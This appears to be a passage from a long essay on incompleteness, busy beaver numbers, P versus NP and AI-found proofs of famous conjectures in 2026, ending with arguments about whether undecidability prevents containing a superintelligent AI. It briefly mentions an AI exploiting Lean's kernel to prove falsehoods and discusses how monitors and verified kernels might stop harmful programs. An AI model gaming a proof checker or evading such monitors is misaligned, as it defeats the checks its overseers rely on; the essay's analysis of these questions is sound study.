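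Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is that every sequence of ordinary whole numbers built in the following way reaches 0. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it reaches 0 after more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

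Goodstein's proof replaces the changing base with the infinite ordinal ω. The number 4 becomes ω^ω, and 26, which is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this theorem, although it can prove each case separately. PA can prove the theorem if we add the form of induction that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, and ZFC can prove it without additions.

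The Paris-Harrington theorem (1977) strengthens a theorem of Frank Ramsey's. Suppose every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured either red or blue. Ramsey's theorem implies that if N is large enough, there is a set of, say, ten numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for triples or larger groups, and for any number of colours. Paris and Leo Harrington added the condition that the set must have at least as many members as its smallest member. PA proves Ramsey's version but not theirs, though it does prove that theirs is equivalent to PA's own 1-consistency. Like Goodstein's theorem, theirs can be proved using Gentzen's induction or in ZFC, so neither is an obstacle to mathematicians, who don't restrict themselves to PA.

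### How simple can an unprovable statement be?

The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962, gives a way to measure limits on finding proofs. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

The fifth busy beaver number is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after this many steps. To prove that this is the maximum, somebody had to show that each of the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state machines either halts within that many steps or never halts. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof in 2024, and the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, checked it.

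No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. A similar argument limits ZFC. Suppose a machine Z with n states searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC and halts if it finds one. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), it could also prove that Z does not halt within that many steps, and therefore that Z never halts. ZFC would then prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n).

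The question is how few states Z needs. *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), an MIT thesis, gave the first upper limit, 340,943 states. A year later its author, Adam Yedidia, had a machine with 7,918, as his supervisor Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced. By August 2025 the record was 432. In September 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked AI companies to pour money into lowering it, and the next month it fell four times in ten days. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits ChatGPT with helping to find two of these machines and Claude with helping to formalize three. The smallest, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October, has 215 states. If standard set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. (The axiom of choice makes no difference to which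 machines it can prove never halt.)

According to theHigherGeometer, someone used GPT-6 Astra in November to find a 192-state Turing machine that halts if and only if Quine's set theory NF is inconsistent. This does not improve the record for the smallest known Turing machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide, because ZFC can prove NF consistent.

ZFC can therefore settle every machine with up to five states but not every machine with 215, and nobody knows where in between it first fails. The upper limit partly reflects how well people and AI systems can compress a program. The MIT thesis also described a machine with 7,902 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. By November 2024, a member of the Lean community (2024) had reduced the machine for the same conjecture to 25 states. Aaronson once guessed that ZF first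 fails at 20 states or fewer, and PA at 10 or fewer. He lowered his guess after seeing how large BB(6) is, according to his comment in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

BB(6) is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The full expression is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, which is itself 10↑↑8 tens high. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding the exact value also requires settling whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. In effect, this machine starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody can prove it.

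Whether Antihydra halts may be independent of ZFC or just very hard to prove. The 215-state machine is no evidence either way, because it was designed to halt only if ZFC is inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that an inaccessible cardinal exists can prove that this machine never halts.

### Proofs that are too long

A statement can be provable in principle and still have no proof that anyone could write down. For example, Gödel's method can be used to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of L with fewer than 10^(10^100) symbols".

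1. If PA had such a proof, it could check the proof and so refute L. PA would then be inconsistent.
2. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of L with fewer than n symbols, and L is true.
3. PA does prove L, by going through every string of fewer than n symbols and verifying that none of them is a proof of L. But by step 2, any proof of L in PA has at least n symbols, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.
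4. If we add Con(PA) as an axiom, steps 1 and 2 become a short proof of L.

In 1936 Gödel announced what is now called the speed-up theorem. A stronger system can shorten the proofs of some sentences that a weaker system already proves, and no computable function limits how much shorter they become.

No program can bound how much shorter proofs become when Con(PA) is added to PA as an axiom. Suppose one could. For any sentence S, "Con(PA) or S" has a very short proof once Con(PA) is an axiom. The program could then compute a maximum length for the shortest proof of "Con(PA) or S" in PA, if there is one, and we could find out whether PA proves it by searching all strings up to that length. But PA proves "Con(PA) or S" exactly when PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves S. That system is consistent, as we saw earlier, and no program can decide what a consistent system with this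 much arithmetic proves.

A new axiom can therefore be useful even for proving theorems that already follow from the old axioms. But an axiom that shortens some proofs enormously may not help prove the theorem somebody is working on.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

A machine can determine whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof with n symbols by trying every string of that length. In a March 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n if the machine uses the best possible method.

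With 50 different symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of length 1,000, so trying them all is hopeless. If the number of steps grew only like n², where n is the length of the proof, a search up to length 1,000 would take about a million steps, times a constant factor. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. He wrote that a machine could then replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, despite the unsolvability of Hilbert's decision problem. One would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

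This is essentially the P versus NP question, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin formulated independently in the early 1970s. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in at most n^k steps for some fixed k, where n is the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Gödel's problem is in NP, because a program can quickly check a proposed proof. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, since one can translate any other NP problem into a question of whether a short proof exists. So a program can answer Gödel's question in at most n^k steps, for some fixed k, if and only if P = NP.

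A program that only answered yes or no would be enough to find the proofs. One could ask whether any proof of at most n symbols begins with a given symbol, try each symbol until the answer was yes, then keep that symbol and repeat for the next position. With 50 possible symbols, this takes at most 50n questions.

The incompleteness theorems do not rule this out. If a statement is independent of ZFC, the program would correctly answer that neither it nor its negation has a proof of the chosen length. The program could not decide which statements have proofs of any length, because no computable limit on length works for all of them, but a mathematician who wants a proof short enough to read or store doesn't need that. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven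 Millennium Prizes, worth $1 million each, because they could use the result to solve the other six problems.

The joke depends on k being small. With k = 100, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols could take 10^300 steps, which is as impractical as trying every string.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best-known hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula such as

(p or q or not-r) and (not-p or r or s) and …,

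with at most three items in each bracket, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Clever methods reduce this to a smaller number raised to the power n, but for decades nobody could do fundamentally better. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): there is a constant c above 0 such that every program that solves 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. ETH implies P ≠ NP but is a much stronger claim.

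AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted another a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the new running time as n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, but extremely slowly. With 2^10,000 variables, it is only about 7.5 times smaller than n, even if we ignore the constant.

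Fortnow also reports a consequence for proof search that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed. If a machine can check a proposed solution in T steps, it can find one in 2 to the power of about T × (log log T)³ / √(log T) steps. If checking a proof of n symbols took only about n steps, this would be faster than trying every string for long enough proofs. But a step in a proof may depend on much earlier lines, and if the checker needs n × log n steps, the advantage disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for network problems whose solutions must be connected. Translating them into 3-SAT in the natural way takes about n × log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to help.

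Neither algorithm has any practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. Anthropic's is better, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version would overtake the best existing methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm built in the same general way could help below about 2^6,000 variables. Practical 3-SAT solvers instead record why each attempt failed so that they don't repeat the mistake, and Fortnow expects them to remain faster.

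The refutation matters more to theorists, who had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. Those arguments now rest on a false premise, although the problems have not become easy. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, replace ETH with an older conjecture, from 1990, which implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. Most of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form. But the main evidence for the older conjecture is that nobody has found an algorithm fast enough to refute it, which was also the main evidence for ETH until October.

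### Why P versus NP is still open

A running time of n^k is far smaller than 2^(n^0.99), so the new algorithms don't settle whether P = NP. Proving P = NP would require finding a much faster algorithm, and proving P ≠ NP would require showing that no fast algorithm works.

Turing's method for the halting problem is not enough to settle whether P equals NP. His argument would still work if all programs could consult the same outside source of answers. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that no argument with this property can settle the question, because P and NP are equal with some sources and different with others.

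*Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The statement is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. It does not imply P ≠ NP, since a program can do more than add and multiply.

Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that we do not understand computation well enough and cannot even explain why neural networks are as powerful as they are. A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. He compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which people eventually proved even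 though that also required ruling out every alternative. Fortnow's reasons show that the problem is hard now, but they don't support a forecast covering decades of AI research. A month earlier, Fortnow had written that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

### Do these limits fall harder on machines?

Independence limits what a formal system can prove, whether a person or a machine is using it. Neither can settle the continuum hypothesis from ZFC alone, and an AI system can use Gentzen's induction or an inaccessible cardinal as easily as a person can. People might be better at judging which new axioms to accept, but the continuum hypothesis gives little evidence of this, since experts have disagreed about it for more than sixty years.

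Very long proofs are harder for people than for computers. A person working through one step per second without sleeping would need about a year and a half to follow the five-state Turing machine that runs longest before halting, whereas a computer can do it in under a second. The proof that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting also depended on computers.

If P ≠ NP, no program can find every short proof quickly. People could do so only if their brains could efficiently solve problems that no computer could, and nothing in their record of finding proofs suggests that they can. P ≠ NP would not prevent a machine from finding most of the proofs that mathematicians want, because it is a claim about the worst cases. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks work well on all the problems we care about.

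Runge proposes a more practical measure, the "machine horizon", which is the set of statements that a given system can prove with at least a chosen probability on a fixed computing budget. People have a similar horizon, with a budget measured in working years. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Some of the rest may be independent of ZFC, but the AI's failure to solve them is no evidence of that. Most may need only a larger budget or a better method.

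## What have AI systems proved, and does proving require understanding?

Computers were proving theorems decades before LLMs existed, but few of these were theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The best-known exception is the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed that three equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them are that the order and the grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

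not(not(A or B) or not(A or not-B)) = A.

In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after searching for about eight days. EQP derived new equations from old ones by substitution, without having learned anything from earlier mathematics. People could check its proof by hand.

### From olympiad problems to open problems

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, LLMs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

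Olympiad problems already have known solutions, so these results did not show that AI could do research. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription in an interview published in December 2025.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought no human should get credit for the solution.

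On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Whether smooth flows can break down like this was one of the Millennium Prize problems. The company released 722 papers on 6 October and three more results on 26 October, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 20 November it announced a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis.

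### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an equivalent form of the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. If each whole number x above 2 were prime with probability 1/ln x, we would expect about 78,600 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error in the expected number of primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

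Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie less than 1/2 from the line, but they could not prove a smaller bound. OpenAI's AI lowered the bound to 3/8 in October.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been working with Claude on several problems for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the timeline in Alpöge's announcement. It begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends with the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

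The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero, many times over, at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones, so if each point is a zero repeated m times, there are at most d/m points. We can detect a repeated zero by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he found the right setting for a substitute for differentiation, and that Claude then suggested a chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Each link replaces one repetition, and a sum over the numbers up to X needs about √X links.

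*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the whole argument, which has three stages:

1. The theta lifts and other tools show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums above the limit, so there is none.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there is none to the left either.

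Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. His announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he called that figure a joke and gave the real length as 60,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that his four-page note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

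### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained on his blog, Xena, how to judge such code. He asks four questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A formal statement of a theorem can look right but be wrong. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's last theorem in which a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will then succeed.

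For the Riemann hypothesis this was simple to rule out. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. As Sutherland records, it is a single line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the definition leaves that point out.)

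Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, presumably because the classification would very likely be false if one of its groups were defined wrongly.

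Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October results that came with Lean code, about 38 fail at this first question, because the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the papers, so this was not deception. But a reader who learns that such a paper "comes with Lean code" may believe that a computer has checked the main result.

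Lean processes every definition and proof when it compiles the code. In September, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code within a day.

Code that compiles may still prove something other than it appears to. It could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add an unproved assumption. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, using Mathlib but none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs then confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

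After the summer's bugs, the kernel was a real concern. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that here. Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof, including con-leche, which has its own soundness proof. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in the code. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to each of the first three questions and certified the proof as valid.

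None of these checks covers a written argument that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem can still be true and the Lean proof valid, but readers cannot use the Lean proof as evidence that the written steps are correct. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no accompanying paper.

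### What Gödel's theorem left open

Gödel's incompleteness theorem never ruled out these AI proofs. A proof in Lean establishes a theorem of a formal system, so incompleteness would have prevented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if the hypothesis had been independent of Lean's axioms, in which case people using those axioms could not have proved it either. For the same reason, the AI proofs do not directly refute Lucas or Penrose, whose arguments are about everything a mind could ever prove and fail on other grounds.

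In 2026, AI systems, which are programs on ordinary digital computers, found several deep proofs using realistic resources. These results count against the further claim that finding deep proofs takes an insight no program can have. The claim has to be limited to realistic resources, because a program could in principle find any proof by trying every string.

Someone who believes in uncomputable insight could answer that the insight came from Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and doubts that current AI could have found it alone. He is probably right about the guidance. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. No mathematician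 guided those searches, so open problems can be solved without human insight during the search, even if the Riemann Hypothesis needed it.

The insight could instead have come from the human mathematics that the systems learned from. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and it is built on Mathlib, which contains the work of hundreds of people. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, so this objection, like Lovelace's, applies to them too. If a program can use what people wrote down to prove what none of them could, then whatever it lacks is not needed for that task. Gödel's own hopes for the mind rested on a different ability, recognizing that a new axiom is true. The AI proofs are no evidence about that ability, because Lean's axioms were fixed in advance.

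Marcus also compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not generalize to much else. He argues that mathematics is unusual because Lean can check whether the AI has succeeded, and that medicine and business have no similar check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. The two agree that success depends on reliable tests but differ over how many important tasks have them. The Deep Blue comparison seems weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the LLMs that prove theorems also write programs and hold conversations.

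### Did anyone build in self-reference?

Gödel's and Turing's proofs both depend on self-reference, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) persuaded many readers that intelligence does too. Hofstadter thought intelligence comes from "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. Penrose reached the opposite conclusion about whether AI could succeed, but he also based it on self-reference.

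In September 2026 Aaronson argued that events had refuted this shared assumption. AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, yet nobody had to design self-reference into the networks, the computers or the training. LLMs can discuss themselves because they can discuss anything in their training data. He compares this with ZFC, which proves theorems about itself although nobody designed it to, and with computers, which can run programs on their own code because they are universal. He adds that the famous uses of self-reference in logic show that some list, proof system or program cannot exist, and that nobody needs such proofs to build something that works. He thinks the idea that succeeded was that intelligence is largely prediction, and that prediction is a form of compression.

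A follower of Hofstadter can reply that strange loops emerge during training, since *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never required anyone to engineer them. Alexis Hunt, commenting on the post, adds that AI models help supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited kind of introspection from outside. Aaronson's argument allows for emergent loops, but it shows that engineers can build AI without understanding or intending such loops, which is enough to refute the view that AI had to wait for a theory of self-reference. He leaves open whether self-reference, or even Penrose's exotic physics, is related to consciousness.

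### Must a proof be intelligible?

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some philosophers doubt that mathematicians should call an argument a proof if it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think this is how proofs justify belief, since a reader can in principle go through the argument without taking anybody's word for it. People who believe the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted 17 million lines of code are relying on something more like testimony.

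That is a fair description of most mathematicians' position, but it also applies to many theorems with readable proofs. Few of those who cite Fermat's last theorem have checked Wiles's proof. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians trust each other in practice and that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes.

A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and an expert had been reading for months. According to Torres, Vakil reported about eight hours after posting it that several people had found problems with the help of AI models.

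In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilization can depend on it. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. He then led a project to formalize the proof so that a computer could check every step down to the axioms, which the referees could not do. The project took about 20 work-years.

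A proof can establish that a theorem is true, and it can explain why. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does the first, so calling it an "empty triumph" is too harsh. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and they can now drop the condition without understanding Alpöge's code. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that most mathematicians also want the explanation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) goes further, arguing that proving theorems is often not the hard part. He describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. On that view, a list of solved conjectures measures only part of what mathematicians do, and perhaps not the most valuable part.

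### Does the machine understand its proof?

Checking a proof takes no understanding, but finding one may require it. We usually judge that students understand a proof if they can adapt its idea, shorten it and explain it to someone else.

Claude does well by the first two standards. It helped adapt Stepanov's idea to a setting where the obvious version fails. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it.

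The explanations are much less impressive so far. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call most of the papers in OpenAI's October release impenetrable, and OpenAI's written Navier-Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible. Poor explanation is only weak evidence against understanding, since some excellent mathematicians also write badly. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that even a perfect explanation would be more symbol manipulation. If we judge understanding by what a system can do with an idea, the evidence from 2026 favours at least partial understanding.

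### From the first proof to a readable one

In the lecture behind *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining a proof, refereeing it and connecting it to the rest of mathematics. By the end of this process, a theorem is, in words McBurnett quotes, "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

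Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on unit distances and Anthropic's earlier work on the zeros of the zeta function because other mathematicians understood the results and built on them. They are less happy with large formal proofs that nobody uses. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the people already working on formalizing it found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. The theorem was not in doubt, so a formal proof was useful only if people could use it for further work.

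Work on the Riemann proof began at once. By 22 November Rubinstein, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, had produced a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements it does not prove, so it is far from a complete readable proof. Sernau's group also posted a longer edition of its code, about 300,000 lines, meant for reading. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments fairly soon. The rewrite that appeared five days after his announcement supports his prediction about length, though a short Lean proof can still be very hard to follow.

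## Do undecidability theorems limit what advanced AI can do or be shown to do?

AI systems have proved famous conjectures despite Gödel's theorem, but researchers have used related theorems to argue for other limits. Some conclude that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Others conclude that LLMs must sometimes make things up, or that no machine can learn to behave like a person. Several of these arguments rely on the undecidability of the halting problem or on Rice's theorem, which extends that result to nearly every other question about what a program does.

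### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it depends only on what a program does with its inputs. "Never outputs an odd number" is an example, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

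1. Suppose a program D can do this for some property. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E lacks the property. (If E has it, consider the opposite property, which D can also decide.)
2. The property is non-trivial, so some program Y has it.
3. Given any program M and input x, write a new program N. It first runs M on x and ignores the result. If M stops, N then treats its own input exactly as Y would.
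4. If M halts on x, N behaves like Y and has the property. If M runs forever, N behaves like E and lacks it.
5. D's answer about N therefore settles whether M halts on x. No program can settle this in every case, so D cannot exist.

### Predicting harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy has to determine whether running a given program on a given input will cause harm.

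For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation and harms nobody, so the new program causes harm exactly if T halts on I. A program that could always predict harm could therefore decide whether any program halts on a given input.

So far, the argument concerns only a method that would work for all programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They also argue that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, would not help. In their view, it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming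 language and take the state of the world as its input.

The proof is correct, but it supports much less than the paper's title claims. The paper's definition requires the strategy to allow every harmless action. A more cautious checker could search for an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it found none. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never allow a harmful one if its axioms were sound and its definition of harm was right. Preventing harm also does not always require predicting it. In the example with HarmHumans, a monitor could run the program and stop it when it reached that routine, without knowing beforehand whether it would. A real monitor would have a much harder job because real harm rarely comes as a single labelled instruction, but that difficulty does not follow from Rice's theorem.

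The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made a more basic objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

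### Proofs about particular programs

The best-known proof about a particular program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. The code is in C, a general-purpose language, so at least some programs written in such languages can be verified.

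In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, announced that it had completed the security proofs for the seL4 kernel on AArch64, a common processor design. The proofs show that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorization, under listed assumptions, including some about the hardware.

The seL4 proof is a stronger reply to Alfonseca and colleagues than CSER's suggestion of avoiding arbitrary subroutines. Applications running on seL4 can be any programs, including ones that simulate every Turing machine or that nobody can predict. The proof covers them all because it concerns only what the kernel permits. A computer can therefore run arbitrary programs while provably limiting what they can do.

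Such proofs used to cost too much for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

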